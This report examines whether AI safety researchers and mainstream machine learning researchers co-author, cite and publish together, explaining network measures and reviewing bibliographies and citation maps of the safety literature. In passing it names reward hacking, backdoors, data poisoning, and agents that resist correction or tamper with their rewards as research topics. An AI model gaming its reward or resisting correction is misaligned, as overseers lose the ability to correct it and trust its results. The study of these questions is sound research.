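# Do AI safety and academic machine learning researchers work together? Evidence from co-authorship, citations and conferences

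## The two research communities and how ties between them are measured

AI safety is research on preventing harm from artificial intelligence, especially the serious and perhaps catastrophic harm that very capable systems could do. Machine learning (ML) is the much larger field that produces those systems, which learn from data instead of following rules written by a programmer. Much of safety research began outside machine learning, among philosophers, small non-profits and online forums, and people on both sides have complained that the two communities hardly know each other's work. One can check this complaint by counting who writes papers together, who cites whom and who publishes where.

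Measuring ties between the two communities requires defining each one, and the definition of AI safety is disputed. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) examine the simplest definition, on which a project belongs to the field if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from AI systems. They find it appealing but argue that it conflicts with how safety researchers and organisations think and talk. It would count a study of biased hiring software as safety research, though many researchers would classify the study as AI ethics, which deals with present harms such as discrimination and loss of privacy. A common, narrower usage limits the AI safety community to researchers whose motive is to prevent serious harm from advanced AI, whether they work at a university, a company or a non-profit, or post on a forum. Mainstream machine learning means the researchers and papers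 of the big peer-reviewed conferences, whatever their topic.

### Where the two communities came from

Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the non-profit now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2000. His writing on existential risk and his Harry Potter fan fiction drew many of today's prominent safety researchers into the field, according to *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, a critical article in Transformer, an online magazine about AI. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, made the "paperclip maximizer" famous in a 2003 paper. This hypothetical AI has the harmless-sounding goal of making paperclips and pursues it with disastrous results for everyone. In 2016 the computer scientist Stuart Russell founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, which established the subject in a leading computer science department.

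*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* appeared the same year. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, treat it as the point where the philosophers' worries became a technical agenda. Its five problems included reward hacking, where a system scores well without doing what its designers wanted, and scalable oversight, the supervision of systems whose work people cannot easily check.

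Companies also hired safety researchers. From the early 2010s DeepMind, and later OpenAI, offered them more computing power and research time than a university could. Transformer reports that from about 2022 both companies tightened limits on what their staff could publish. Non-profits such as Redwood Research and Apollo Research also grew, funded mostly by donors close to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that ranks AI among the gravest risks. Much of the discussion took place on LessWrong, a community forum, and from 2018 also on its more selective offshoot, the Alignment Forum. Working on alignment professionally is not enough to become a member of the Alignment Forum, because existing members must first come to trust the newcomer's posts.

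Krueger (2023), in *Publish or perish*, a post on that forum by an AI professor, divides the safety community into three groups: academics, staff at the companies that build large models, and everyone else, with the forums and effective altruism making up much of the third. His complaint about unpublished work concerns only that third group. A study that samples university authors and one that samples forum authors could therefore reach opposite conclusions about how separate safety researchers are from academic machine learning, and both could be right.

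Academic machine learning relies more on conferences than on journals. Authors usually post a preprint, which is a public, unreviewed draft, and submit the same paper to a conference such as NeurIPS, ICML or ICLR, where several reviewers score it. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) reports that ICLR 2026 received 19,525 valid submissions and 76,139 reviews, and accepted 5,355 papers. According to *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To* (2026), ICLR reviewed 972 papers for its 2018 meeting and 40,458 for its 2027 meeting.

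Conference acceptance is also an imprecise judgment. In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS gave a sample of submissions to two independent committees. In each year, roughly one in two papers that got past one committee failed with the other. *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* (2026) uses this result to argue for redesigning the process. ML researchers have also often read an important paper as a preprint on social media before any conference publishes it. Both communities therefore circulate work before review, but ML authors normally go on to submit it, while for years many safety authors did not.

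### The claim and what hangs on it

This report examines whether safety and mainstream ML researchers rarely write papers together, cite each other, or publish in the same places. Such separation would matter because work that outsiders never read can keep mistakes they would have caught, and because people tend to repeat work they have not read.

Mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer what a neural network computes, is a well-documented case of repeated work. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) tell its history in *Mechanistic?*. Researchers in natural language processing (NLP) had published analyses of the insides of language models since 2016 and had a popular workshop on the subject from 2018. A few years later, a different group began studying the same models, many of its members drawn by arguments about existential risk. Until mid-2023, this group shared most of its results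 on blogs, forums and chat servers and at invitation-only workshops, and many NLP researchers did not know the group existed.

When mechanistic interpretability papers did reach the conferences, NLP researchers complained in public that the newcomers were reinventing old tools. One of them, Yonatan Belinkov, said a paper had failed to engage with about five years of work on its topic. According to *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), mechanistic researchers replied that their detailed accounts of mechanisms gave deeper insight than the older methods. Saphra and Wiegreffe have published in the older NLP tradition, and much of their evidence for the clash consists of social media posts. Their evidence establishes that the grievance was real and that some methods overlapped, but a collection of complaints cannot show how often safety researchers duplicate earlier work.

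There is even less data on whether safety research lacks outside scrutiny. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, coded ten alignment papers and found none that cited an independent replication, outside audit or external red-team study (an organised attempt to make a system fail) of its central claim. With only ten papers, the true share that cite such a check could be as high as 28%, and a single person did the coding. The pilot also didn't examine ordinary ML papers, so it cannot show that safety research is checked less than mainstream ML. Navaie's larger argument is that safety research would not solve its main problem by simply merging with mainstream ML and adopting the habits of its conferences, because mainstream ML rewards good average performance, while a safety claim has to rule out rare disasters.

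Some safety researchers think the benefits of staying separate outweigh the drawbacks. In the discussion under Krueger's post, one commenter estimated that preparing results for an ML conference could halve some people's technical progress, and thought that academics who care about existential risk would bring the good ideas into academia anyway. Another replied that forum authors easily mistake duplicate work for progress, where a reviewer would quickly spot the duplication. Others opposed publication because they feared it would speed up dangerous capabilities. ML conferences are also a poor venue for some research. In *An alignment journal*, MacKinlay and Riedel (2026) announced a new peer-reviewed venue for foundational research that deserves more rigour than a blog post but does not improve scores on standard benchmarks.

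### Measuring separation

*Coauthorship and citation in scientific publishing* (Martin, Ball and colleagues, 2013) defines two kinds of network that can represent a literature. In a co-authorship network, each point is a researcher, and a tie joins two researchers who have written a paper together. In a citation network, each point is a paper, and an arrow runs from the citing paper to the cited one. Citations have a direction, unlike co-authorship ties, so safety papers could cite mainstream ML papers constantly without being cited in return.

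A paper with k authors adds at most k(k − 1)/2 ties to a co-authorship network, so three authors can add three ties and fifty can add 1,225. Papers by large teams can therefore account for most of the ties. In a century of physics papers, Martin and colleagues found that removing the 0.7% of papers with the longest author lists cut the average researcher's collaborators from 59 to 17. One company report with a long author list could similarly inflate the number of ties in a small network of safety researchers.

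The plainest measure of separation is homophily:

homophily = ties between members of the same group / all ties

On its own the figure is hard to read, because some same-group ties would arise if people chose co-authors blindly. Newman, in *Mixing patterns in networks*, corrects for this with the assortativity coefficient:

r = (observed same-group share − expected same-group share) / (1 − expected same-group share)

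Every tie has two ends. If safety authors hold a fraction a of all ends and ML authors hold the remaining fraction b, the expected share of ties within a group under random pairing is a² + b². An r of 0 means random mixing, an r of 1 means that no tie connects the two groups, and a negative r means that people work across the groups more than they would under random pairing.

Suppose four authors work on safety, four work on mainstream ML, and ten co-authorship ties join them, with four ties inside each group and two between the groups. Homophily, the share of ties that are within a group, is 8/10, or 80%. Each group holds 10 of the 20 tie ends, so if ties formed at random the expected share would be 0.5² + 0.5² = 50%. The assortativity coefficient is therefore r = (0.8 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.6.

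For comparison, Newman gives an r of 0.586 for American college football teams, which play mostly within their regional conference, and 0.621 for heterosexual couples in a 1992 San Francisco study, sorted into four racial and ethnic groups. The second value is slightly above the toy network's, even though only 74% of the couples are in the same group. With four groups, chance alone would produce just 31%.

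Group size can have an equally large effect in the opposite direction. Suppose safety authors held 5% of the tie ends in a network of the whole ML field. Random mixing would then produce a homophily of 0.05² + 0.95², or 90.5%, so a finding that 90% of collaborations stay inside the group would describe two communities that mix freely.

How researchers are labelled matters as much as size. Suppose W is reclassified as a safety researcher because of a joint paper with A. Nobody's co-authors have changed, but three ties now cross between the two communities, homophily drops to 70% and r falls from 0.6 to 0.34. Disagreement over what counts as AI safety can therefore change the results. People who work in both fields have no natural label, yet they are the people a study of ties between the fields most needs to classify correctly.

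Homophily and r also don't reflect which authors have the crossing ties. If the four authors in each group form a ring (A–B–C–D–A and W–X–Y–Z–W), the two crossing ties could both belong to A, who has written with W and X, or they could link A with W and C with Y.

| Measure | Both crossing ties belong to A | Crossing ties A–W and C–Y |
|---|---|---|
| Homophily | 80% | 80% |
| Assortativity coefficient r | 0.6 | 0.6 |
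| Average shortest path inside a group | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| Average shortest path across groups | 2.5 | 2.25 |
| Betweenness of A | 12.5 | 5 |
| Largest connected component without A | 4 of 7 authors | 7 of 7 authors |

The shortest path between two researchers is the route from one to the other that uses the fewest ties. When A holds both crossing ties, the shortest path from C to Z is C–B–A–W–Z, which has four ties.

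A person's betweenness is the number of pairs of other authors whose shortest path runs through that person. If several paths tie for shortest, each counts as an equal fraction of the pair. A is on the shortest path for all twelve pairs that link B, C or D with an ML author. A is also on one of the two equally short paths between B and D, which adds a half.

The largest connected component is the biggest set of authors in which every author is linked to every other, directly or through other authors. Removing A from the first version disconnects the two communities, while in the second they stay connected whichever author is removed. The connection between two communities may therefore depend on a single broker in one field but not in another with the same r.

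An overall r can hide local differences too. *Multiscale mixing patterns in networks* (2017) presents five networks of 40 points and 160 ties that all have an r of 0 but different local patterns of mixing. In AI safety, interpretability researchers might work closely with mainstream ML researchers while theorists of agency rarely do, and an overall r would not show that difference.

Missing data can make researchers look less connected than they are. Newman's *Who is the best connected scientist?* reports that the largest group of authors linked by co-authorship included about 93% of authors in biomedicine but only 57% in computer science. Newman thinks the likely reason is that the computer science archive held preprints from only about 160 participating institutions. A corpus of conference papers that leaves out forum posts could hide real chains of collaboration in the same way.

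### Checking against chance

The formula for r already accounts for chance in one way. A null model tests the result more directly. Researchers scramble the network many times, recompute the measure each time, and count how often the scrambled versions are at least as separate as the real one.

One method keeps every tie in place and shuffles the group labels. Eight authors can form two groups of four in 35 ways. In the version where A holds both crossing ties, the true grouping keeps 80% of ties inside groups, and none of the other 34 keeps more than 60%. Random labels would match the observed separation one time in 35, or about 3%. The average over all groupings is 43%, slightly below the formula's 50%, because nobody can be their own co-author. In a network of thousands, this difference is negligible.

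Another method keeps the labels and rewires the ties. It repeatedly picks two ties, say A–B and W–Z, and swaps partners to get A–Z and W–B. Each author keeps the same number of co-authors. Roytburg and Miller ran both tests in their study of safety and ethics researchers.

The choice of null model can change a finding. *Edge interventions can mitigate demographic and prestige disparities* (2025) measured homophily in computer science co-authorship against a null model that accounts for how many ties each person has. It found strong racial homophily in the largest groups, but not the tendency of men to write with men that some earlier studies had reported. The paper suggests that those studies may have controlled too little for network structure, though computer science may also differ from other fields.

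A paper by ten safety researchers produces 45 same-group ties from one decision to collaborate. A null model that moves ties one at a time treats them as 45 separate choices, which makes the evidence for separation look stronger than it is.

### Grouping papers without labels

Citation studies often use an algorithm to group papers into clusters, which are sets of papers with many citations among themselves and few to other papers. Many of these algorithms search for the grouping that maximizes the numerator of r, observed minus expected. Clusters found this way will look separate because the algorithm selects for separation, so it is more informative to check whether safety papers form their own cluster or are scattered among the ML clusters.

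Papers can also be close without citing each other. Bibliographic coupling links two papers by the references they share. Write c(i, k) = 1 if paper i cites work k, and 0 if it does not. Then:

coupling of papers i and j = sum over all works k of c(i, k) × c(j, k)

If one paper cites works 1, 2 and 3 and another cites 2, 3 and 4, their coupling is 2 because they share two references. *StatCite* (2026) compares coupling with co-citation, which counts the later papers that cite both. Coupling is fixed at publication, while co-citation builds up over years, so coupling is better suited to a young field like AI safety. It is weak evidence of contact, though. Co-authors know one another, as *Reference-Based Publication Networks with Episodic Memories* points out, but researchers with coupled papers may never have heard of each other.

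### Three relations that can come apart

Co-authorship, citation and a shared venue are different kinds of "engagement". Co-authorship records joint work, which is why Roytburg and Miller preferred it to citation, a noisier sign of how one group receives another's ideas. A citation shows at most that somebody knew of a paper, and authors cite to criticise or to be polite as well as to build on a result. A shared venue shows that two papers passed the same kind of review. A single ICLR has accepted more than 5,000 papers, so researchers who published there may never have met.

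Researchers commonly cite people they have not written with. *Evolution of interdependent co-authorship and citation networks* (2019) summarises earlier research which found that prominent scientists tend to cite one another closely but seldom write together. In *A Small World of Citations?*, Wallace, Larivière and Gingras (2012) studied eight specialties and found that, excluding self-citations, researchers had little tendency to cite people close to them in the co-author network. In physics, however, Martin and colleagues found that authors often return citations, especially those from former co-authors.

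Self-citation can make research communities look more insular than they are. It made up about 20% of citations in the physics data for over a century. If researchers in two equally sized groups cited their own papers at that rate and otherwise cited at random, 60% of their citations would stay within their group, even though they showed no preference for the work of others in it.

Researchers who know each other well can still be far apart in a co-authorship network. Duncan Watts and Laszlo Barabási both study social networks, and they already knew each other and each other's work when Newman traced the shortest chain of co-authors between them. The chain ran partly outside their field, through a paper on spin glasses, a topic in the physics of magnetism.

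Interpretability is a case in which two groups shared a venue but citations between them were lacking. By 2024 ICLR had accepted both older NLP work on individual neurons and newer mechanistic papers, and the complaints about missing references came after mechanistic researchers had started to publish at academic conferences. The overlap in venues was also only partial. Saphra and Wiegreffe note that mechanistic researchers were deliberately trying to publish at general ML conferences but still avoided the specialised NLP tracks, where the people working on the most similar problems were presenting.

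## Bibliographies and text maps of the safety literature

Any count of ties between the two communities starts with a list of safety papers. *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database* (Riedel and Deibel, 2020) provides one that later projects reused. TAI stands for transformative AI, roughly AI that would change the world as much as the industrial revolution did.

### A list of papers chosen by motive

Riedel and Deibel wanted to help donors judge safety organisations by their research, so they tried to cover completely only the work that 17 such organisations had produced since 2016 in conventional formats, such as preprints, articles, books and reports. The 17 included DeepMind, OpenAI, Russell's centre at Berkeley, and non-profits such as MIRI. This core of the database had about 360 items. The database also had about 570 other items, including blog posts, older papers and papers from other institutions,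 but Riedel and Deibel do not claim to cover these completely.

Riedel and Deibel included only papers that addressed the challenge of making transformative AI go well and were motivated by it. A paper didn't have to mention transformative AI, because the subject would have looked too strange at some institutions. But they left out any paper that someone would probably have written without this motive. This excluded most research on adversarial examples (inputs altered slightly to fool a model), which ML researchers study for other reasons.

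The rule makes overlap harder to find, because a paper that both communities would have wanted to write probably fails the test and is left off the list.

Riedel and Deibel also measured collaboration, but only among the 17 organisations. For each pair, they calculated what share of one organisation's papers also belonged to the other. A paper belonged to an organisation if an author worked there or if the paper acknowledged its funding, so two organisations could share a paper even if one of them had only funded it. A paper by DeepMind staff and an ordinary university ML group would count as DeepMind working alone. The table therefore covers contact within the safety community but not contact with mainstream ML.

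The organisations' technical safety papers fell from 73 in 2019 to 50 in 2020, mostly because there were fewer conference papers. Riedel and Deibel considered the pandemic, a move to blog posts and delays in hearing about new work, but found no explanation convincing. The delays should also have affected papers on governance and forecasting, but the number of those had not fallen.

The drop is much smaller, from 92 to 82, if we include the technical papers Riedel and Deibel found from elsewhere. Papers from outside the 17 organisations must therefore have risen from 19 to 32, or from 21% of the total to 39%. This might be an early sign of safety research spreading into the rest of ML, but the evidence is weak because they found outside papers mainly through the reference lists of review articles, a process they considered too noisy for analysis.

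They were just as wary of their citation counts. They wrote that citations measure, at best, how much people discuss a paper, and compared this to Twitter, where the most discussed topics are not the most important ones. Papers on the border of the field, such as those about self-driving cars, have wider audiences and can dominate a ranking. The counts were also bare totals from Google Scholar, which don't show whether the citing authors work on safety or on mainstream ML, information that a study of separation would need.

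### Motive or relevance

Jacob Steinhardt, an ML researcher at Berkeley who works on safety, challenged the rule in the discussion under *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database*. The list included AugMix, a paper on making image classifiers more robust, but omitted another robustness paper from the same year with the same first author and four times as many citations. Steinhardt wrote that the main difference was that AugMix had co-authors at DeepMind. The list also covered DeepMind's work on adversarial robustness fairly thoroughly but left out papers from Zico Kolter's academic group on almost identical topics, even though some of the DeepMind papers built on that group's results.

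Steinhardt suspected that people who try to judge motives end up relying on an organisation's reputation. He asked Riedel to imagine that a few MIRI researchers were working on verification, which means trying to prove mathematically that a neural network will behave as specified, while the rest of academia ignored them. He thought their papers would have qualified easily. But many academics had taken up verification, because early papers by Kolter's group and Steinhardt's own had shown how to make progress. On Steinhardt's account, a list based on motive can drop a line of safety research because mainstream ML has adopted it, and so count fewer safety papers when contact between the fields succeeds.

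Riedel conceded that the rule could favour known organisations and said that, for consistency, he would drop the hypothetical MIRI papers and many of the DeepMind ones. He used "motivation" to mean that a topic was unusually likely to lead to results on transformative AI, whatever the author's private reasons. He also faced practical limits because the database was a side project, he was not an expert in the field, and there were far too many relevant papers to include them all. Steinhardt could not offer a quick alternative, but he thought early papers that opened up a productive line of research should count.

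A few months earlier, Leech (2020), in *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large*, had dropped motive altogether. Leech, then a PhD student, counted any research that helps to solve the problem of controlling artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do whatever people can. He estimated the relevant share of academic AI research as follows:

relevant share = (C × CS × SL) + (S × SL)

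C is the share of AI research that aims to make systems more capable, and S is the share that aims to make current systems safe. CS is the fraction of capabilities research that overlaps with this short-term safety work, and SL is the fraction of short-term safety work that also helps with long-term safety. Leech multiplied the result by the number of academic computer scientists working on AI, which he put at 84,000 to 103,000. He then assumed this research was 80% less effective than work aimed directly at AGI.

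With invented values of 90% for C, 2% for S, 5% for CS and 10% for SL, the relevant share is 0.65%, or 585 people out of 90,000. After the discount, they are equivalent to 117 dedicated safety researchers. For comparison, Leech counted 94 people who had posted on the Alignment Forum since late 2018, of whom he knew 37 to be full-time. If SL were 1% instead, the 117 would fall to 12, because SL multiplies both terms. The estimate is therefore proportional to how far work on today's systems carries over to much more advanced ones, which people in the field disagreed about.

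Leech concluded that academia's contribution was at least of the same order as the dedicated community's, though he had little confidence in the particular figures. He excluded well-known academic safety centres from the academic total to avoid counting them twice. He thought perhaps a third of dedicated safety work took place at universities, so comparing universities with everyone else would divide the work differently than he did.

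Commenters mostly accepted that the overlap existed but thought Leech had overrated it. One gave about 30% weight to his being roughly right, and guessed that the dedicated community did about 70% of the work by value. In the invented example, with 110 dedicated researchers, that would raise the discount from 80% to about 92%. This commenter believed that the core problems of alignment, the task of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend, need focused attention from people trying to solve them.

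The same commenter noted that Leech's own check had found nine academic contributions in two decades, while he credited the dedicated community with two more significant ones in a single year. Leech answered that the nine were just those he had happened across. Another commenter compared the argument to saying that animal welfare is not neglected, since a huge academic field studies animals.

Even if Leech was right, researchers can be useful to one another without being in contact. One of his examples, the Stanford Center for AI Safety, worked on many relevant topics without mentioning AGI or alignment. Its researchers could have helped people who wrote on the Alignment Forum without ever having heard of them. A network study that used the relevance test would find little separation, because the test counts thousands of ML researchers and most of their co-authors as part of the safety field.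 A study that used the motive test would start from people who already tend to know one another.

### Sorting papers by their wording

Instead of judging each paper, researchers can use software to group similar texts. In *Understanding AI alignment research*, Kirchner, Smith and colleagues (2022) started with Riedel and Deibel's list and added papers from other bibliographies and a newsletter, which gave them 707 arXiv preprints. They combined these with 2,138 posts from the Alignment Forum. Posts made up three quarters of the texts, though a typical post is a smaller piece of work than a paper.

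Forum posts usually had one author and almost never more than a few, while some of the preprints had more than 60. This was partly because the forum did not let all users add co-authors until 2019. Single-author posts add no ties to a co-authorship network, so the people who write most on the forum can look isolated in it even if they often discuss their work with others.

To group the texts, Kirchner and colleagues fed each title and abstract to SPECTER, a language model that converts a text into a list of 768 numbers. Texts on similar subjects get similar numbers. Many forum posts have no abstract, so the researchers used the opening paragraphs instead. An algorithm then sorted the texts into five clusters. The researchers chose a name for each cluster after looking at its most prolific authors and most common words.

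| Cluster | Subject | Mostly appears on | Most prolific authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent alignment | Systems that act in an environment and usually learn from rewards | arXiv | Levine, Abbeel, Dragan |
| Tool alignment | Systems that turn an input into an output, such as language models | arXiv | Steinhardt, Hendrycks, Hubinger |
| Alignment foundations | Basic concepts and formal theory | Alignment Forum | Armstrong, Garrabrant, Demski |
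| Value alignment | Working out what people want and keeping AI from acting against it | Alignment Forum | Armstrong, Byrnes, Christiano |
| AI governance | Politics, economics and ethics of the move to advanced AI | Alignment Forum | Kokotajlo, Dafoe, Worley |

The most prolific authors on agent alignment are Berkeley professors with long records at mainstream ML conferences. Academic ML researchers produced a large part of what this corpus defines as applied alignment research. The divide between the communities seems to fall within alignment research, between applied work and theory.

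In their forum summary, *A descriptive, not prescriptive, overview of current AI Alignment Research*, Kirchner and colleagues went further, calling the foundations research insular and largely disconnected from the applied clusters, and noting that a few people wrote a disproportionate share of it. They counted authorship directly but inferred the disconnection from a map that places texts by their wording, and they acknowledged that differences in format between posts and preprints biased the map. A forum post and a conference paper on the same idea would probably appear some distance apart. When they later added more arXiv papers, some of the gap between foundations and agent alignment filled in.

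They found those additional papers with a classifier that scored each paper on how much it resembled alignment research. They trained it on the alignment preprints and 1,679 other arXiv papers that those preprints cited, holding back a fifth of each set for testing. On the test papers, the classifier reached an AUC (area under the curve) of 0.75, which means that a randomly chosen alignment paper had a 75% chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen cited one. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5, and complete separation would give 1.

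So in one pair out of four, the ordinary paper looked more like alignment research than the alignment paper did. That's a lot of overlap in content, but there are several reasons to treat 0.75 as a minimum for how distinguishable the two literatures are:

- The comparison papers were ones that alignment researchers had chosen to cite, so they were already closer in subject than a random ML paper.
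- Some of them may have been alignment papers that the bibliographies had missed.
- SPECTER's developers had used citations to teach it which papers are related, so it tends to place a paper near the ones it cites.
- The classifier was a simple one and saw only titles and abstracts.

Kirchner and colleagues also ran the classifier on arXiv's entire artificial intelligence section. Most papers scored close to 0%, and a smaller group scored close to 100%. Alignment research in 2022 therefore resembled the part of ML it drew on but differed from most other AI research. However, the section includes older subjects such as planning and logic, so the comparison covered more than mainstream ML.

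Kirchner and colleagues added all 4,621 papers that scored above 75% to their original collection of 707. They chose the cut-off after skimming the results, and the AUC was 0.75, so many of the additions may be ordinary ML papers. The original collection had shown a steep fall in alignment preprints after 2019, much like the one Riedel and Deibel could not explain. Kirchner and colleagues attributed the fall in their data to bibliographies that nobody had updated since 2020, and in the larger collection it became a rapid rise. Missing papers probably also explain much of the drop from 73 to 50, but they don't explain why governance papers held up.

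### Safety research in peer-reviewed journals and conferences

For *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) searched two large indexes of mostly peer-reviewed research in November 2023. They looked for papers that combined a term for AI or machine learning with a word beginning "safe", "robust" or "align", and they also followed references from 11 influential papers, including *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. The search produced 2,783 candidates, and after reading them they kept 383. Like Riedel and Deibel, they required papers to be motivated by safety, but their definition was much broader. A paper had to state a clear need for safe AI, and the danger could be as ordinary as a misread road sign.

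The largest group of papers in the field dealt with noise and outliers, such as training data with wrong labels. The smallest dealt with undesirable behaviour, which includes agents that resist correction or tamper with their own rewards. Only some of the papers on undesirable behaviour discussed existential risk directly.

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh also mapped which terms occurred together in titles and abstracts, and found four clusters. One concerned people and society, with terms about trust and accountability. Another concerned safe reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error without taking dangerous actions. A third covered supervised learning, mostly classifying data, and the fourth covered adversarial attacks and defences.

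They argue from this map that AI safety continues ordinary engineering safety. Safe reinforcement learning resembles control theory, robust classification resembles reliability engineering, and defence against attacks resembles computer security. They worry that presenting the field as being about existential risk drives away researchers who care about safety for other reasons, though they also say that existential risk remains worth studying.

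Their evidence supports part of this, since many peer-reviewed papers do give safety as a reason for the work and have little to do with existential risk. Their estimates of the topics' relative sizes are less reliable, because a search for "robust" returns many papers about noise. They infer continuity with engineering from similar concerns, but did not check whether the 383 papers cite safety engineers, or whether the papers' authors have any contact with the community around the Alignment Forum.

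Reinforcement learning is prominent in both maps, and the work on neural networks that Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh found roughly corresponds to the tool alignment cluster that Kirchner and colleagues identified. But the foundations research that formed the largest cluster in Kirchner and colleagues' map hardly appears among the peer-reviewed papers, because most of it was on a forum that the review left out. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh list this omission as a limitation and describe the forums as central to certain communities. Conversely, a forum reader in 2022 would have seen little of the literature on mislabelled data.

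Their review contains one hint that the two groups are converging. Earlier studies of how to train safer agents mostly responded to technical difficulties in reinforcement learning, while more recent ones explicitly aim to align a system's rewards with human goals. Academic researchers had begun to describe their work in the alignment community's terms, though they may not have been in contact with it.

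An even simpler test is to count the papers that use the field's name. Azmi, Abdul Rahim and Hassan (2025), in *Global Trends and Governance Insights in AI Safety*, collected 608 Scopus records with "AI safety" or "safe AI" in the title, abstract or keywords, about a third of them from 2024. Some of that growth must be new research, but some may come from researchers putting a newly popular label on work they would have done anyway.

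An ordinary ML paper on robustness to noisy data shows how far the rules diverge:

| Study | Size of the collection | Would the noise paper count? |
|---|---|---|
| Riedel and Deibel | About 360 items in the core list | No, because someone would have written it anyway |
| Leech | A share of 84,000–103,000 academics | Partly, at a steep discount |
| Kirchner and colleagues, classifier | 4,621 added papers | If its abstract reads like alignment research |
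| Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh | 383 papers | Yes, if it gives the need for safe AI as a reason |
| Azmi and colleagues | 608 records | Only if it uses the phrase "AI safety" or "safe AI" |

Text comparisons can also follow two literatures over time. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) found that the wording of AI safety and AI ethics papers had grown more similar. Safety papers had drifted towards the average ethics paper, but not vice versa. The paper presents this result as exploratory, since such measurements are too coarse to show what the two literatures agree on. It also says that recent convergence may partly reflect AI writing tools, which make scientific prose more uniform. The same problem will affect any later comparison of the wording of safety and mainstream ML papers, because researchers in both fields use these tools.

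## What citations show

A citation is better evidence of contact than shared wording, which can occur even when neither author has heard of the other. Authors normally have to know about a paper before citing it, though some now let language models pick their references.

### Safety research on a map of science

Toner and Acharya (2022), in *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, looked for safety research on a citation map of all the sciences. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University made the map with an algorithm that sorted papers from large scholarly databases into clusters based on which papers cite which.

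Toner and Acharya covered three kinds of technical work. Robustness research tries to stop systems from failing on unusual or hostile inputs. Interpretability research tries to explain what happens inside a model. In reward learning, a system infers what people want from their behaviour or feedback, so that nobody has to write the goal down exactly. The search had four steps:

1. They took keywords from three summaries of the field, including "adversarial example", "human feedback" and "corrigibility" (an AI's openness to correction). They left out "distributional shift" because authors use it all over machine learning.
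2. They listed every cluster in which at least 5% of the papers contained a keyword and at least half of the papers were about AI. There were 42.
3. They read the titles of 20 to 30 recent papers from each cluster and dropped those on other subjects, such as spelling correction and health records, which left 13.
4. They read a random sample of abstracts from each of the 13 and dropped any cluster where fewer than 40% of the papers looked relevant. Eight clusters remained, with 15,197 papers.

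| Area | Main subject of the cluster | Papers | Estimated share relevant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness | Adversarial examples | 4,406 | 96% |
| Robustness | Adversarial examples, poisoned training data, backdoors | 967 | 82% |
| Robustness | Testing and verifying ML systems | 781 | 79% |
| Interpretability | Making neural networks easier to understand | 3,521 | 86% |
| Interpretability | Extracting decision rules from neural networks | 1,483 | 79% |
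| Reward learning | Robots that learn from people, mostly by imitation | 2,252 | 68% |
| Reward learning | Inferring goals from behaviour or feedback | 1,352 | 81% |
| Reward learning | People teaching and correcting robots | 435 | 62% |

The shares are rough. Toner and Acharya give a margin of 10 percentage points either way, and their appendix gives 56% for the cluster on inferring goals, while the main text gives 81%.

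Robustness was the most cohesive of the three areas, and adversarial examples dominated it. The robustness clusters contained almost no papers before 2014, when researchers first reported that tiny changes to a picture could make a network classify a school bus as an ostrich. A follow-up paper from 2015 had more than 6,000 citations. This is the clearest case of safety research inside machine learning, but Riedel and Deibel left most of it out of their database, which selects papers by motive, because they judged that ML researchers would have done it anyway.

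Interpretability also had its own clusters. The field's most cited paper by far was a 2014 study of image-recognition networks. Toner and Acharya discarded a cluster of 548 papers on language processing because only about 16% looked relevant, though they were especially unsure of that figure. The cluster included work on how neural networks represent language, the kind of research that NLP researchers later accused mechanistic interpretability researchers of ignoring.

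Research on reward learning appeared among robotics papers. Its most cited work was a 2009 survey of robots that learn from demonstrations, followed by two early papers on inferring goals from behaviour. Stuart Russell co-wrote one in 2000, sixteen years before he founded his safety centre. Toner and Acharya thought reward learning fitted awkwardly under "AI safety". They knew of individual researchers who worked on it for safety reasons, but much of the research in these clusters seemed to have other aims, such as making robots more responsive to their users.

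The search could find only topics whose papers cluster together. It would have missed any safety topic fully absorbed into mainstream ML, because that topic's papers would be scattered among ordinary ML clusters. Toner and Acharya point out that some reward-learning papers probably sat in a general deep reinforcement learning cluster, which they would not have counted. This limitation makes safety research look somewhat more self-contained than it is.

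### The cluster with the philosophers

Toner and Acharya also found a ninth cluster, of 1,268 papers, which had failed their test because fewer than half of its papers were about AI. They judged about 41% of the cluster relevant to AI safety. It contained philosophical writing on AI risk and superintelligence, futurism, studies of public opinion and a small amount of technical safety research.

Its most cited work was Ray Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near*, a popular book from 2005 that many AI researchers view with scepticism. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* came second, followed by Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and a 1988 book by the roboticist Hans Moravec.

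Around 2021, citations connected mainstream ML with the safety topics that ML researchers had their own reasons to study. Writing about advanced AI as a danger in itself was mostly in another part of the citation network, near books for the general public.

Jehn, Engler and colleagues (2025) mapped literature from the safety side in *The state of global catastrophic risk research*. They collected 3,437 documents that mention "global catastrophic risk" or "existential risk" and linked them by the references they share, a method called bibliographic coupling. References that many documents cite got less weight. If 100 documents in the collection cite *Superintelligence*, sharing it adds 1/100 to the link between any two of them, while a reference that only two documents cite adds 1/2.

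After removing irrelevant material, such as medical papers that use "existential risk" in another sense, Jehn and colleagues had 1,105 documents in ten clusters. AI received more attention than any other risk, with climate change close behind. The AI cluster shared an especially large part of its references with the cluster of founding texts. They attribute this overlap to the early scholars' interest in AI.

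This fits what Toner and Acharya found, but we can learn little from it about machine learning. Typical ML papers never mention existential risk, so they were not in the collection. The map therefore cannot show whether papers on AI risk share more references with papers by philosophers or with papers by ML researchers.

*The evolution of citation graphs in artificial intelligence research* (Frank, Wang and colleagues, 2019) found that early AI researchers often cited philosophy, while modern ones mostly cite mathematics and computer science. Safety researchers who build on philosophy are therefore using sources that other AI researchers now cite less often, which suggests some distance between the two literatures.

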